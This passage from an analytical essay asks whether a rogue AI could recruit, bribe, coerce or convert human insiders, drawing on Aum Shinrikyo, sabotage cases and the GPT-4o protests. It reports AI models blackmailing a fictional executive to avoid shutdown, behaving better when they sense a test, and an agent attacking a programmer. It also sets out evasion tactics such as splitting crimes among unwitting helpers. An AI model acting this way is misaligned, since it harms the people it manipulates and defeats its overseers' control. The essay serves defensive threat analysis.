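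Krook, a legal scholar, is mainly interested in who would be guilty if such an arrangement led to a crime. English law has the concept of an innocent agent, a person who carries out part of a crime without knowing it. In an old case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. She didn't know about the poison, so the court convicted Saunders of murder. An AI could use people in the same way by dividing a crime into tasks that each look harmless. In a bank robbery, for example, one person might rent a van and another drive it to an address, and neither would have to know about the bank.

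The law normally deals with this by blaming the planner. If the planner is an AI acting against its user's wishes, Krook argues, there may be nobody to blame. The AI is not a legal person, the user and developer did not intend the crime, and the driver didn't know about it. Krook proposes making users and hired workers liable for commonly known risks even without intent. A worker who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking may already be guilty under existing law.

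Such a rule might help somewhat by making hired workers more careful, but legal liability doesn't deter a rogue AI or people who have no idea that anything is wrong. Premise 2 depends more on how much of an attack innocent agents can carry out. They are well suited to preparation, but the final step is harder to disguise, because the person driving the van away from the bank will hear the alarm and the person raising the chlorine dose can read the dial. To get an innocent agent to take that step, the AI has to deceive someone with access, as it would with the forged notice.

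Dividing a plan into harmless pieces also works only while nobody sees the pieces together. Each worker sees one task, but a hiring site that keeps records can see every task a customer has posted. Spreading the tasks over many sites and accounts makes them harder to connect, but the AI then has to open more accounts and coordinate more workers, any of whom may fail to turn up.

### Where the money would come from

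A rogue AI could get money by using a payment card its user had given it, selling freelance work, stealing, or asking for donations, as Truth Terminal did. Krook mentions an agent that began mining cryptocurrency (earning coins by running computers) without being asked, while Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, was training it. The agent did not spend the money on a plan, so the incident shows only that an AI may start earning money without instructions.

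Lack of money would probably not stop an AI from hiring people. Truth Terminal came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency, enough to pay 50,000 people $1,000 each. But to bribe a particular insider, an AI has to offer enough for that person, and some people will refuse any amount.

Payments leave records, and the Russian cases give some idea of what those records would show. RUSI describes three saboteurs who each received around $1,000 from the same cryptocurrency wallet. Analysts traced the payments to one source, probably a broker who exchanged cash for cryptocurrency. In another case, Laken Pavan, a Canadian teenager, got about $600 for reconnaissance in Poland. The payers in both cases made no special effort to disguise the transfers. But the authorities usually learn which wallets matter only after an arrest, and many of the businesses that turn cryptocurrency into cash barely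 check their customers' identities. RUSI recommends enforcing the existing identity rules on those businesses and freezing suspicious wallets faster.

A single $600 payment looks like any other, so investigators need to connect several payments to see a pattern. Payment checks are therefore more promising against an AI that hires hundreds of people than against one that bribes a single operator. They are also more likely to identify the recruits than the employer, since investigators may be able to trace the payments only as far as a broker. Identifying the recruits could still be enough to defeat premise 3, because the police can stop a plot without knowing that an AI is behind it.

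Identity checks would be a more direct obstacle. An AI has no passport, so wherever a bank or hiring site really verifies its customers, the AI needs either a convincing forgery or a person to open the account. It can hire someone to do this, but that person then knows something about the scheme, and investigators can trace the account to them.

### Coercion

A coerced insider gives an attacker the same access as a bribed one. Some threats require physical force. For example, the gang that robbed the Northern Bank in Belfast in 2004 held the families of two bank officials hostage. An AI could do this only with accomplices who knew exactly what they were doing. But it could threaten to publish someone's secret, and then publish it, without any help.

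In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested whether AI models would coerce people. It gave 16 leading models from several developers access to email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. None of the models did so in a version where nobody threatened to replace them and their goals didn't conflict with the company's.

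Anthropic has reported that its Claude models from Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) onward never choose blackmail in this test. They may have improved partly because they recognize the test. In a variant of the original experiment, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, but in fewer than 7 percent of those where it concluded it was being tested. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved somewhat more often when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test.

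Krook cites the original experiment as showing that AI is capable of blackmail. The experiment showed that many models in 2025 would send a threat, which is evidence that an AI might attempt coercion. It is weak evidence that coercion would succeed, because the executive was fictional and nobody had to decide whether to give in. The researchers had also put the secret in the inbox and left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. Outside the experiment, an AI would have to discover a secret, confirm it, and judge correctly that the target feared exposure more than the consequences of obeying.

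An AI would also reveal itself by making a threat. The executive in the scenario learned from the blackmail message that the company's AI had turned against him, while he could still switch it off. An AI could pose as a human, but the target would still know that somebody was attacking and might tell the police or their employer. In the recruitment model used earlier, a threat may raise both *p*, the chance that the target agrees, and *q*, the chance that they report the approach.

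At least one milder attempt has occurred outside the laboratory. Krook reports that after a programmer rejected code submitted by an AI agent, the agent published a personal attack on him, which the programmer took as an effort to shame him into accepting the code. He had little to hide and responded by writing about it publicly, but someone concealing an affair or a crime might not have risked that.

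Employers can influence that choice. An operator who expects to lose their job if the secret comes out has two reasons to obey a blackmailer, keeping the secret and keeping the job. The plant can remove the second by promising not to punish staff for the secret if they report the threat. A plant could hardly overlook an earlier theft of chlorine, but the promise could cover affairs, debts and embarrassing photographs, which don't endanger the water supply.

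## Converting people to a cause: Aum Shinrikyo and its scientists

A convert, who has adopted the attacker's cause, may keep helping for years, accept much greater risks and ask for no pay. A bribed operator stops helping when the money stops, and a deceived one stops on learning the truth. A converted operator at the water plant could wait months for a night when the chlorine alarm was out of order. About a third of recent American spies acted mainly out of loyalty to another country or cause, but passing on secrets is much less extreme than mass murder.

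The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo got doctors and scientists to help it attack the Tokyo subway with sarin, a nerve agent, in March 1995. In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues reconstructed how the group came to do this. They held 25 interviews with six members, some of them on death row. The members had a motive to say that they only followed orders, but their trials were over, and the researchers found that they often admitted responsibility. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological weapons program, refused to talk.

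### The scientists and how they joined

Aum grew out of a yoga studio that Chizuo Matsumoto, a nearly blind acupuncturist, opened in Tokyo in 1984. He later took the name Shoko Asahara. In 1985 a popular magazine printed a photograph in which he seemed to float above the floor. The photograph attracted many people who wanted similar experiences. The group had about 4,000 members by the end of 1989. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts membership in Japan at about 10,000 by 1995.

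Hideo Murai, who became Asahara's chief of science, had studied physics and done research at Kobe Steel. He lost interest in the job, read Aum's publications on yoga and psychic powers, and resigned in 1987. Fumihiro Joyu, a telecommunications engineer, left Japan's space agency after one month. Tomomasa Nakagawa, a doctor, had been slipping into altered states of consciousness and wanted an explanation. Masami Tsuchiya, a chemist, had what he took for an out-of-body experience at his first session, while looking at a photograph of Asahara. His parents later locked him in at home, and he escaped to Aum.

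These men all found Aum before 1990, when it began trying to make biological weapons, and seem to have come for spiritual reasons. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) repeats a report that Tsuchiya joined because Aum had better laboratories than his university. That seems unlikely, since he spent his first year as a full-time member on religious training.

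Scientific training didn't protect Aum's scientists, and it may have helped Aum. According to *Syncretism in Japanese New Religions*, members judged religious leaders by evidence, and they trusted Asahara because he led the way in ascetic practice and appeared to have mystical powers. Someone who had an out-of-body experience in Asahara's studio may feel that they have tested his claims. Wide reading didn't protect people either. Fair Observer's *Cult Attraction* (2015) describes a student of Indian philosophy who had read more than 2,000 books on religion before he picked up a couple of Aum's books and joined.

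Whether an AI could copy Aum's success depends partly on why people joined. If Aum had a mind control technique that worked on anybody, an AI could learn it and use it on the plant operator. The scholar Toshihiro Ota rejects that explanation in *The "Mind Control Fantasy" in Japan After Aum Shinrikyo* (2025), and the leaders' life stories mostly support him, because these men were already searching for something when they found Aum. *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?* notes that people who join abusive groups need not have been mentally ill beforehand. More often, they are going through a crisis or a change in their lives, have few friends, and need meaning. However, the Senate investigators found strong evidence that Aum also used drugs, sleep deprivation and isolation. These methods would work better on people already living in its buildings, so they may better explain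 why members stayed than why they joined.

### Commitment by steps

People usually join an abusive group through a series of small decisions, such as attending a meeting, then a longer seminar, then a stay. The last step in Aum was a large one, since members who became monks or nuns had to give the group everything they owned and cut off their families and friends. Three people had done this by the end of 1986, and 390 had by the end of 1989, about a tenth of the membership.

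Aum's leaders also moved into crime gradually. In September 1988 a member accidentally drowned during training. Aum was about to apply for legal status as a religion, so Asahara called his senior followers together, told them that publicity would slow the group's growth, and asked what they thought. Nobody objected to hiding the death, and they burned the body. The dead man's friend Shuji Taguchi knew what had happened and decided to leave. In February 1989 five of the leaders strangled him on Asahara's orders. Two months later Asahara preached that an enlightened person may kill somebody whose bad karma would otherwise lead them to hell.

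That November, six followers murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for members' families, along with his wife and their one-year-old son. Nakagawa, who had been a monk for only about two months, was one of the six. Afterwards an aide read the killers the part of the criminal code that set death as the penalty. Bleek points out that such crimes made it hard to leave, because anyone who left was already guilty.

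Nakagawa told Danzig and colleagues that the murders left him nervous and depressed. Asahara had him shut in a cell barely big enough to lie down in, where videos of Asahara's sermons played around the clock for a month. Nakagawa said this strengthened his trust in Asahara. When the interviewers asked whether any later violence had troubled him, he said that unfortunately it hadn't.

Asahara always assigned each crime to several people. Toshihiro Ouchi, one of Taguchi's killers, testified that they watched one another, and that each assumed somebody else would speak up if the act was wrong. Members also reported their own lapses. Ouchi's sister told him how the leaders had disposed of the drowned man's body, then confessed to Asahara that she had told him, because she believed Asahara could read minds.

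Deception as well as belief led Tsuchiya to make sarin. In 1993 Murai told him that enemies might attack Aum with chemical weapons and that the group needed a small sample for analysis. Tsuchiya thought this was legal and ordered equipment openly through an Aum company. Murai asked him for 70 tons only after he had succeeded. This was more than four years after Tsuchiya's first yoga session. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, Aum had songs in praise of sarin that year.

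### Money, weapons and failure

Unlike Russia's saboteurs, who work for pay, Aum's followers gave money to their leader, Shoko Asahara. Japanese officials estimated the group's assets at about $1 billion. It took in members' savings and houses, and it earned money from computer shops and noodle restaurants. It also rented out headgear, for $10,000 a month, that supposedly matched the wearer's brain waves to Asahara's. The group controlled about two dozen properties in Japan, including a complex near Mount Fuji with a sarin factory. The United Nations estimated that the factory and its contents cost $30 million.

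Aum also had converts inside other organizations. Former followers told the Senate investigators that Aum had recruited about 100 current and former members of Japan's armed forces, though the forces admitted to only 20. Soldiers helped Aum burgle a Mitsubishi Heavy Industries plant, and police arrested a Mitsubishi employee for helping to steal research data. Police also found a list of dozens of Aum members who worked for big electronics and chemical companies.

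Aum's biological attacks all failed. The group sprayed material around Tokyo in 1990 and 1993 and tried again in 1995, but it isn't known to have made anybody ill. In June 1994, members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto to kill judges who were about to rule against the group in a lawsuit. The judges survived, but the wind carried the gas to nearby homes, where it killed eight people. The sarin attack on the subway on 20 March 1995 killed 13 people, and a later death brought the toll to 14. More than 6,000 people are counted as injured, but that figure includes most of those who sought compensation, and Danzig and colleagues think that only a few hundred suffered serious physical harm.

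With so much money and so many graduates, Aum might have killed far more people. It didn't partly because Asahara gave important jobs to the people he trusted most. Endo had trained in virology, but his program used bacteria. He owed his high rank largely to his religious standing and his success at raising money, and he kept his program through years of failure. Tsuchiya was a much better scientist but ranked lower, so he had to give way when senior members who knew little chemistry preferred a worse method.

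Secrecy made this worse, because Aum avoided outside suppliers and experts for fear of discovery. It built poor equipment itself and couldn't get a second opinion on why its attacks had failed. Its leaders also ignored warnings they did receive. In December 1993 an engineer told Murai that the truck he had designed to release sarin would catch fire. Murai told him to build it anyway, and it caught fire during the attack. The driver, Tomomitsu Niimi, nearly died of sarin poisoning, but he recovered and took part in further attacks, which few people hired for a few hundred euros would have done.

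These failures are only partly reassuring, because Aum kept returning to its weapons programs and improving them. Nakagawa believed Aum would have been mass-producing sarin within a few more years.

### Why the police acted late

People outside Aum complained about the group throughout the six years between Taguchi's murder and the police raids. Parents wanted their children back, a magazine ran a seven-part exposé in 1989, and neighbors reported foul smells. Sakamoto's relatives found an Aum badge in his home after he disappeared, but police did not come to question the group until 16 days after the murders, when Asahara had already left for Germany.

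Aum had become a legally recognized religion that August, after its members harassed officials and threatened to sue the governor of Tokyo. Japanese authorities generally left religions alone, and the police were also divided into separate local forces. After the Matsumoto attack, they suspected a man who lived next to the site and had chemicals at home, although the gas had put his wife in a coma.

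In November 1994, police found traces of sarin production in soil near Aum's factory, and newspapers reported the discovery on New Year's Day. The police couldn't charge anyone with making sarin, because Japan had no law against producing poison gas. They planned a raid after a fingerprint linked a member to a kidnapping. According to the Senate investigators, soldiers who belonged to Aum warned the group, and it attacked the subway before the raid.

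The limited police pressure on Aum did have some effect. When police arrested three leaders over a land purchase in 1990, Aum expected a search and dismantled its weapons facilities. It destroyed its stock of sarin because of the news reports of January 1995, so it had to make a new and much weaker batch in a hurry for the subway attack. Investigators can therefore seriously set back an attacker who depends on believers, even before they know what they are looking for.

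### An AI in Asahara's place

Aum is an incomplete test of premise 1, that every hardened system has people who can open it, because the group mostly tried to build its own weapons. When it needed access, it found some through believers and sympathizers. Danzig and colleagues think Endo got his anthrax bacteria from a contact at his old university, but this was a harmless strain used in vaccines. A sympathizer may not have access to what an attacker needs.

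Aum gives more support to Premise 2, that a rogue AI could get some insiders to act for it, than the persuasion experiments do, since the most harmful request in those was for a signature. Asahara got educated people to commit murder, and few of those he asked seem to have refused, but he asked very few. Bleek counts roughly a dozen members who personally carried out attacks, or about one in 800 of the Japanese membership. Police had arrested about 400 people by the autumn of 1995, or about 4 percent of that membership, though many of them were probably not involved in violence. The other members may never have learned what their leaders were doing, so we can't tell how many would have agreed to take part.

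Suppose an AI had a million followers as devoted as Aum's ordinary members, and one in 800 would kill for it. That would be 1,250 people. If one person in 10,000 has access to something really dangerous, the chance that at least one of the 1,250 does is only about 12 percent. The AI would do much better to choose people with access first and then try to convert them, but unlike Aum's scientists, those people might not be looking for a cause.

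An AI would also lack much of what held Aum together. Asahara met his senior followers in person. They lived in his buildings, away from their families, and he could lock up those who wavered or have them killed. The isolation seems to have mattered a great deal. When Aum ran 25 candidates in the 1990 parliamentary election, many monks and nuns who had left the compounds to campaign went back to their old lives after contact with the outside world. A plant operator who talks to an AI in the evening still sees colleagues at work and family at home. Researchers disagree about how much recruiters matter, according to *Evidence of Psychological Manipulation in the Process of Violent Radicalization*. Some think that people are radicalized mainly through friends and groups. If so, an AI might have to create a community of believers before it could convert anyone to violence.

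On the other hand, an AI could talk to every follower every day and remember everything they had told it. Asahara soon had too many followers to perform his initiations himself, and Aum sold them his blood and bathwater as substitutes.

A rogue AI could also supply expertise, which would remove some of the causes of Aum's failure. A group whose leader was also its best scientist wouldn't need to choose between loyal people and skilled ones. But expert advice would not have been enough for Aum, since Murai ignored an engineer's warning. Some of the skill Aum lacked was practical. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig as saying that growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel. An AI could coach a beginner, but the beginner would still have to practice, and would make mistakes that other people might notice.

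Conversion supports premise 3, that the AI could succeed before anyone exposed it, because it seems to lower *q*, the chance of a report. Ouchi's sister reported what she knew to Asahara, not to the police. Even Kazuaki Okazaki, one of Sakamoto's killers, who ran off with $1.5 million of Aum's money, used what he knew to bargain with Asahara. The people who did complain were parents, neighbors and journalists, who would have less to see if someone was converted in private on a phone, though the company running the AI might have a record of every conversation. But conversion is slow. Nakagawa took part in murder 21 months after he joined, and a delay like that would give defenders much longer to notice something than the two days M&S had.

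Premise 4 holds that rules requiring several people to act together would not stop the AI. Aum's killers always worked in groups, and being in a group made them less likely to object. Two keyholders who belong to the same movement may therefore be no safer than one, but an AI that has converted only one of them still has to win over the other. Premise 5 holds that societies can't spread protective rules widely enough. Japan had failed to outlaw the production of poison gas, but this was an oversight it could easily have corrected.

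### People who campaign for a chatbot

Users' reaction to losing GPT-4o gives some idea of how much devotion an AI can inspire without compounds or a human leader. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, with GPT-5. Within hours, thousands of people were protesting online, many under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend." OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days.

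*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from the nine days around the change. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent expressed dependence on it for work. Posts that described the change as taking away users' choice were more likely to appeal to rights in their protest. So a large part of the campaign resembled an ordinary consumer protest. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) emphasizes grief more, and mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal.

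OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. Far fewer people wrote them. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, or about four posts per account. At that rate, Wu's posts would come from about 16,000 accounts. The actual number is probably lower, because committed campaigners will have posted many more than four times in eight months.

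Users formed these attachments quickly and without living in a compound. GPT-4o had been available for less than 15 months when OpenAI first removed it. Some users wrote about the model in almost religious terms, asking OpenAI to "keep the soul." Lai also describes research on the closure of Soulmate, a companion app, after which some users tried to "reincarnate" their companion on another service. The cases of so-called AI psychosis mentioned earlier involve more extreme beliefs, but individual cases don't show how common such beliefs are. Talk of a soul is also very different from Aum's doctrine, which told followers whom to obey and whom they could kill.

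Attachment is different from willingness to commit a crime. The protesters signed petitions, wrote testimonials and complained to the company, all of which is legal and takes little effort. Aum's members were also attached to Asahara, and most of them apparently never hurt anybody. Those who killed for him had gone through further steps, including concealing a death, accepting a doctrine that excused murder, and realizing that they could no longer go back. Nothing comparable happened to GPT-4o's users, so we can't tell from their campaign how many would have taken such steps if the model had led them to.

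The campaign is more worrying if the target is an AI company employee who could copy the model before its retirement. Asahara had to invent a cause that required crimes, but people who love a model already want it to keep running, as a rogue AI would. An employee who felt as these users did might think of stealing the model as a rescue, and persuading them to do it would take far less conversion than persuading someone to poison a town. The employee's colleagues might not share the feeling, though. In November 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote "I hope it dies soon" about GPT-4o.

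## Trust: anonymity, credibility and secrecy as limits on recruitment

A user who loves a chatbot may help it out of affection, but most insiders would be dealing with a stranger. Suppose a stranger writes to the plant operator and offers $200,000 for a higher chlorine dose. Even a willing operator has to believe that the money will come and that the stranger isn't a police officer and won't turn them in or blackmail them afterwards. Premise 3, that the AI could recruit someone before anyone exposed it, depends partly on how well an unseen partner can settle these doubts.

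### How criminals come to trust each other

People planning crimes can't advertise freely or ask a court to enforce a deal. In *Codes of the underworld*, the mafia scholar Diego Gambetta examines how they manage to cooperate anyway. *Criminal ISO other criminals*, a blog post that quotes the book, gives the example of someone who says he is ready to deal and wears dark glasses. This isn't enough to show that he is a criminal, because an undercover officer can do both.

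A signal is convincing if an impostor would find it hard to send. Committing a crime in front of a new partner works well because police officers are usually not allowed to do it, and it also binds the people who take part. Partners can also exchange compromising secrets, which Gambetta calls "information as hostage," so that each can punish the other for a betrayal.

An AI is badly placed to show that it can be trusted. It can't commit a robbery with the operator, and it has no family or freedom to lose. The operator has no leverage over it unless they find out that it is a rogue AI, which is the fact most likely to get it destroyed. But the AI has a record of everything the operator wrote. One advantage of an AI as a partner is that the police can't offer it a shorter sentence for naming its accomplices.

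Even human recruiters who meet their targets struggle to establish trust. In 2020 Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian, flew to the United States to persuade an acquaintance to plant malware on his employer's network. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Egor Igorevich Kriuchkov* (2020) describes the bargaining in detail, because the employee reported the offer and the FBI recorded the later meetings. Kriuchkov took the employee to Lake Tahoe, paid for nearly everything and offered $500,000. The employee asked for $1 million, with $50,000 in advance in case Kriuchkov's gang didn't pay. Kriuchkov thought this reasonable, but asked what would stop the employee from keeping the advance and doing nothing.

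The gang replied that it never paid in advance. It suggested escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the job is done, and Kriuchkov offered to record a video of himself promising to pay. The gang then agreed to an advance of about $10,000 in bitcoin but delayed the payment. The employee was pretending to cooperate on behalf of the FBI, so his demands don't show what a willing recruit would have asked for. But the gang took them seriously, and after 18 days the two sides still hadn't settled who would take the first risk.

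### How reports limit the number of recruits

The earlier model of recruitment covered a single recruit, but an AI may need several. If each person approached has a chance *a* of agreeing and a chance *r* of reporting the approach (*p* and *q* in the earlier model), the chance of getting one recruit before the first report is still *a*/(*a* + *r*), so the chance of getting *k* is (*a*/(*a* + *r*))^*k*.

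Suppose 2 percent of people agree and 10 percent report. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured either rate. *r* should count only the reports that recipients act on.

| Share of reports acted on | Effective *r* | One recruit | Two recruits | Three recruits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.10 | 17% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Half | 0.05 | 29% | 8% | 2% |
| One in five | 0.02 | 50% | 25% | 13% |
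| One in twenty | 0.005 | 80% | 64% | 51% |

The AI would benefit far more if defenders ignored 19 out of 20 reports than if it became much more persuasive. If defenders acted on every report, doubling the AI's persuasiveness would raise its chance of getting one recruit only from 17 to 29 percent.

The formula assumes that the AI approaches people one at a time, that their responses are independent, and that there are always more people to try. The last assumption fails at a small site. If only 20 people can open a system, the AI's chance of getting one recruit is 15 percent when defenders act on every report and 32 percent when they act on one in twenty. In the second case, the AI usually runs out of people before it finds a willing one.

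The formula also assumes that the first report anyone acts on immediately ends the whole attempt. An AI could try to get around this by approaching 100 people on the same morning. There would be an 87 percent chance that at least one agreed, but the AI could also expect ten reports, so the outcome would depend on whether the recruit or the investigators moved faster. A report may also end only part of an attempt, as when Coinbase caught some bribed staff without discovering the wider campaign.

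There is a little evidence on how often people agree. Krebs on Security describes how a man named Medayedupin emailed strangers asking them to help hold their employers to ransom. He reportedly told investigators that nobody accepted for almost a week, but that he received thousands of inquiries once he was in the news. We don't know how many emails he sent, and some of the inquiries may have come from journalists or pranksters. Still, publicity seems to have attracted more interest than his emails did, although he had only about $2,000.

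### How an AI could look trustworthy

The easiest solution for an AI is to pose as an ordinary employer, as the Russian front in Latin America did, or as a friend in trouble, so that it doesn't have to ask for a criminal's trust. When the request is plainly a crime, it might do better to pose as a government, which has money and a reason to want secrets. Jonathan Toebbe, a nuclear engineer with the US Navy, offered submarine secrets to a foreign country in April 2020. That country gave his package to the FBI in December, according to ClearanceJobs (2021), and an agent began writing to him, posing as its representative. Toebbe was cautious. CBS News' *Navy nuclear engineer and wife arrested for trying to sell submarine secrets* reports that he asked for a sign at the country's embassy in Washington, and the FBI arranged a signal at a place associated with the country. The FBI also sent him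 $10,000 in cryptocurrency as a "good faith" payment, according to Coffee or Die.

Toebbe then sold his secrets in stages. According to the US Department of Justice, he left an encrypted memory card inside half a peanut butter sandwich and sent the key only after he had received $20,000. He sold a second card the same way for $70,000. Because he sold in stages, neither side risked much by going first. The arrangement protected him from a buyer who wouldn't pay, but not from the police. KTSA reports that he once suspected a trap but carried on.

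Toebbe had volunteered, so he presumably wanted to believe his buyer. But the case shows that even a cautious person with a security clearance can be wrong about who an unseen partner is. An AI would have trouble placing a signal at an embassy, though it could pay someone to leave one somewhere less well guarded.

Paying in stages also works less well when the crime can't be divided. An operator can sell documents one at a time, but poisoning the water is a single act. Whichever side goes first, by paying or by acting, takes nearly all the risk, however many small payments came before.

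A recruiter with a reputation has something to lose by cheating. In *'You'll never need to work again'*, Tidy describes an offer he received as a BBC reporter from someone who claimed to represent Medusa, a ransomware gang. The recruiter offered him 15 percent of any ransom in exchange for access to his work laptop, then raised the offer to 25 percent. He sent Tidy a US government warning that attributed more than 300 victims to the gang. When Tidy later suggested that this might be a trap, the recruiter sent a link to Medusa's site on the dark web. He also promised a deposit of half a bitcoin, about $55,000, through a criminal forum.

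To build such a reputation, a rogue AI would have to commit crimes under one name, and each crime would give investigators more evidence. It might instead be able to use an existing gang's reputation. The Medusa gang lets other criminals sign up to use its platform, and an AI that signed up could recruit in the gang's name.

Some recruits don't demand much proof. Russia's saboteurs often received less than promised, and new ones kept coming. But they were mostly people with little money and little to lose, unlike an operator with a career and a pension.

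### Criminal smart contracts

Escrow only shifts the trust problem to a third party, who could steal the money or work for the police. A smart contract could replace that third party. It is a program that runs on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together, and it can hold money and pay it out automatically when its conditions are met. If the program has no cancellation clause, even its author can't take the money back.

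Juels, Kosba and Shi used the term "criminal smart contract" in their 2016 paper *The Ring of Gyges*. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), they suggested that such contracts could replace honor among thieves. The survey's example is a contract that offers a reward to anyone who can prove to it that they vandalized the Washington Monument.

One way to do this would be for the vandal to give the contract a coded description of the planned damage in advance, including an odd detail that nobody would guess. When the news reports appeared, the vandal would reveal the description, and an AI connected to the contract would compare it with the reports. The vandal wouldn't have to trust whoever offered the reward, and whoever offered it wouldn't have to pay for a crime that never happened.

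A contract can check only data. It could confirm by itself that a stolen cryptographic key is genuine, so it would suit an insider who sells keys. To confirm a physical act, it has to rely on news reports, photographs or sensors, all of which can be wrong or forged. The news would report that an operator had poisoned a town but not that one had left a gate unlocked, so the contract couldn't verify the unlocked gate.

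A smart contract deals fairly well with a recruit's fear of not being paid, but it does little about the fear of a trap because it can't show who is behind it. The police can fund one as easily as a criminal can, and prompt payment doesn't help a recruit who is under arrest. Publicly offering a reward for sabotage at a named plant also warns the plant.

### How long recruits keep a secret

An AI that recruits people still needs them to stay quiet. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimates how long a group can keep a secret, to show that a faked moon landing would have been exposed long ago. If each of *N* conspirators has a chance *c* of giving the secret away in a given year, on purpose or by accident, the chance that at least one does so that year is φ = 1 − (1 − *c*)^*N*. Grimes treats leaks as random events that happen at a rate of φ a year, so the chance of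 exposure within *t* years is 1 − e^(−φ*t*).

He estimated *c* from three real scandals by assuming that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Scandal | People counted | Years to exposure | Estimated *c* per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
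| Flawed forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

With the lowest of these values, a hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 would have a 95 percent chance of exposure in less than four years. About 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5 percent chance of exposure.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, finds several faults with Grimes's argument. Grimes used only conspiracies that came to light, which probably makes *c* too high because the best-kept secrets are missing. He also counted whole workforces as conspirators, which makes it too low. If only 300 people at the National Security Agency knew enough about PRISM to expose it, the estimate for that case should be 100 times higher. And many conspiracies, including a takeover, need secrecy only until they achieve their aim.

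Grimes's mathematics also had an error: in his version for shrinking groups, the chance that a secret has already leaked can fall over time, which is impossible. A reader's comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), pointed this out. The journal's editor agreed, but noted that the results for groups of constant size were unaffected. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, uses a formula that avoids the problem.

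None of these corrections matters much for a small group. If ten recruits had to keep quiet for a year, the chance of exposure would be about one in 24,000 with Grimes's lowest value of *c* and one in 400 with his highest. People hired online are probably less discreet than government employees, but even if *c* were 1 percent, the chance would be only about 9 percent. Ross likewise concludes in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that the argument from leaks can't rule out small conspiracies that don't need new members.

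A rogue AI needs recruits, at least at the start, but Grimes's model leaves out the people who refuse to join a conspiracy. If 2 percent of people agree, an AI has to approach about 500 to get ten recruits. The other 490 or so have heard the offer and have no share in the profits, so they are a much bigger danger to the AI than the ten who accepted. The plot is therefore most exposed while the AI is still recruiting.

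### Whether to admit to being an AI

An AI could tell people that it is an AI instead of posing as a human. For ordinary work, this puts off most people, but not all. ARY News' *AI Manager Role Accepted by 15 Percent of Americans in New Poll* (2026) reports on a Quinnipiac University survey of 1,397 American adults in March 2026. Fifteen percent were willing to have an AI program as their direct supervisor and 80 percent were not, according to Power Systems Design. RentAHuman, where people sign up to work for AI agents, claimed 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of its launch, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026).

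None of this shows how many people would commit a crime for an AI. If disclosure put off would-be criminals as often as it puts off job seekers, *a* would fall from 2 percent to about 0.3 percent, and the AI's chance of recruiting someone before being reported would fall from 17 percent to 3 percent. Disclosure would probably also raise *r*, because a bribe offer from an AI is more alarming than one from a human stranger.

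Some people might be more willing to help an AI because it is an AI. The users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o available are one example, and others may think that an AI would govern better than people do. An AI that can identify such people has good reason to be honest with them and lie to everyone else. Each one would still be a large risk, because a sympathizer who changed their mind would know exactly what to report.

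### Traps and reporting lines

Defenders can use the recruit's fear of a trap by setting traps. When the employee in Nevada reported Kriuchkov, the FBI had the employee pretend to be interested instead of arresting Kriuchkov straight away. If defenders did this after every report, and 2 percent of the people approached agreed while 10 percent reported it, five out of six people who seemed willing would be working for the police. The AI could test them by asking them to commit a small crime first, but this takes time and creates evidence.

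A site could also create decoys, such as online profiles of employees who don't exist. Suppose the site acts on only one report in twenty. If one profile in ten were a decoy whose messages went straight to investigators, the AI's chance of getting one recruit before it is exposed would fall from 80 percent to about 15 percent. This would work only if the decoys were convincing, and an AI that researched its targets carefully might notice that some had no past. Test offers to real employees would be harder to spot. They would make every genuine offer look like a possible trap, though staff might resent being repeatedly tested with fake bribes.

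Traps depend on somebody acting on the first report, and the delay before that happens varies widely. FBI agents were watching Kriuchkov four days after he made his offer. The US Department of Justice gave much of the credit to the company, which called the FBI promptly. Toebbe's package took more than eight months to reach the FBI. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the forensic scandal, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors over about five years, and they ignored him. Tidy consulted a senior editor before he replied to the gang, but three days later he still hadn't spoken to the BBC's security team. The gang lost patience and flooded his phone with login requests. Accepting any one of them by mistake would have let the gang in.

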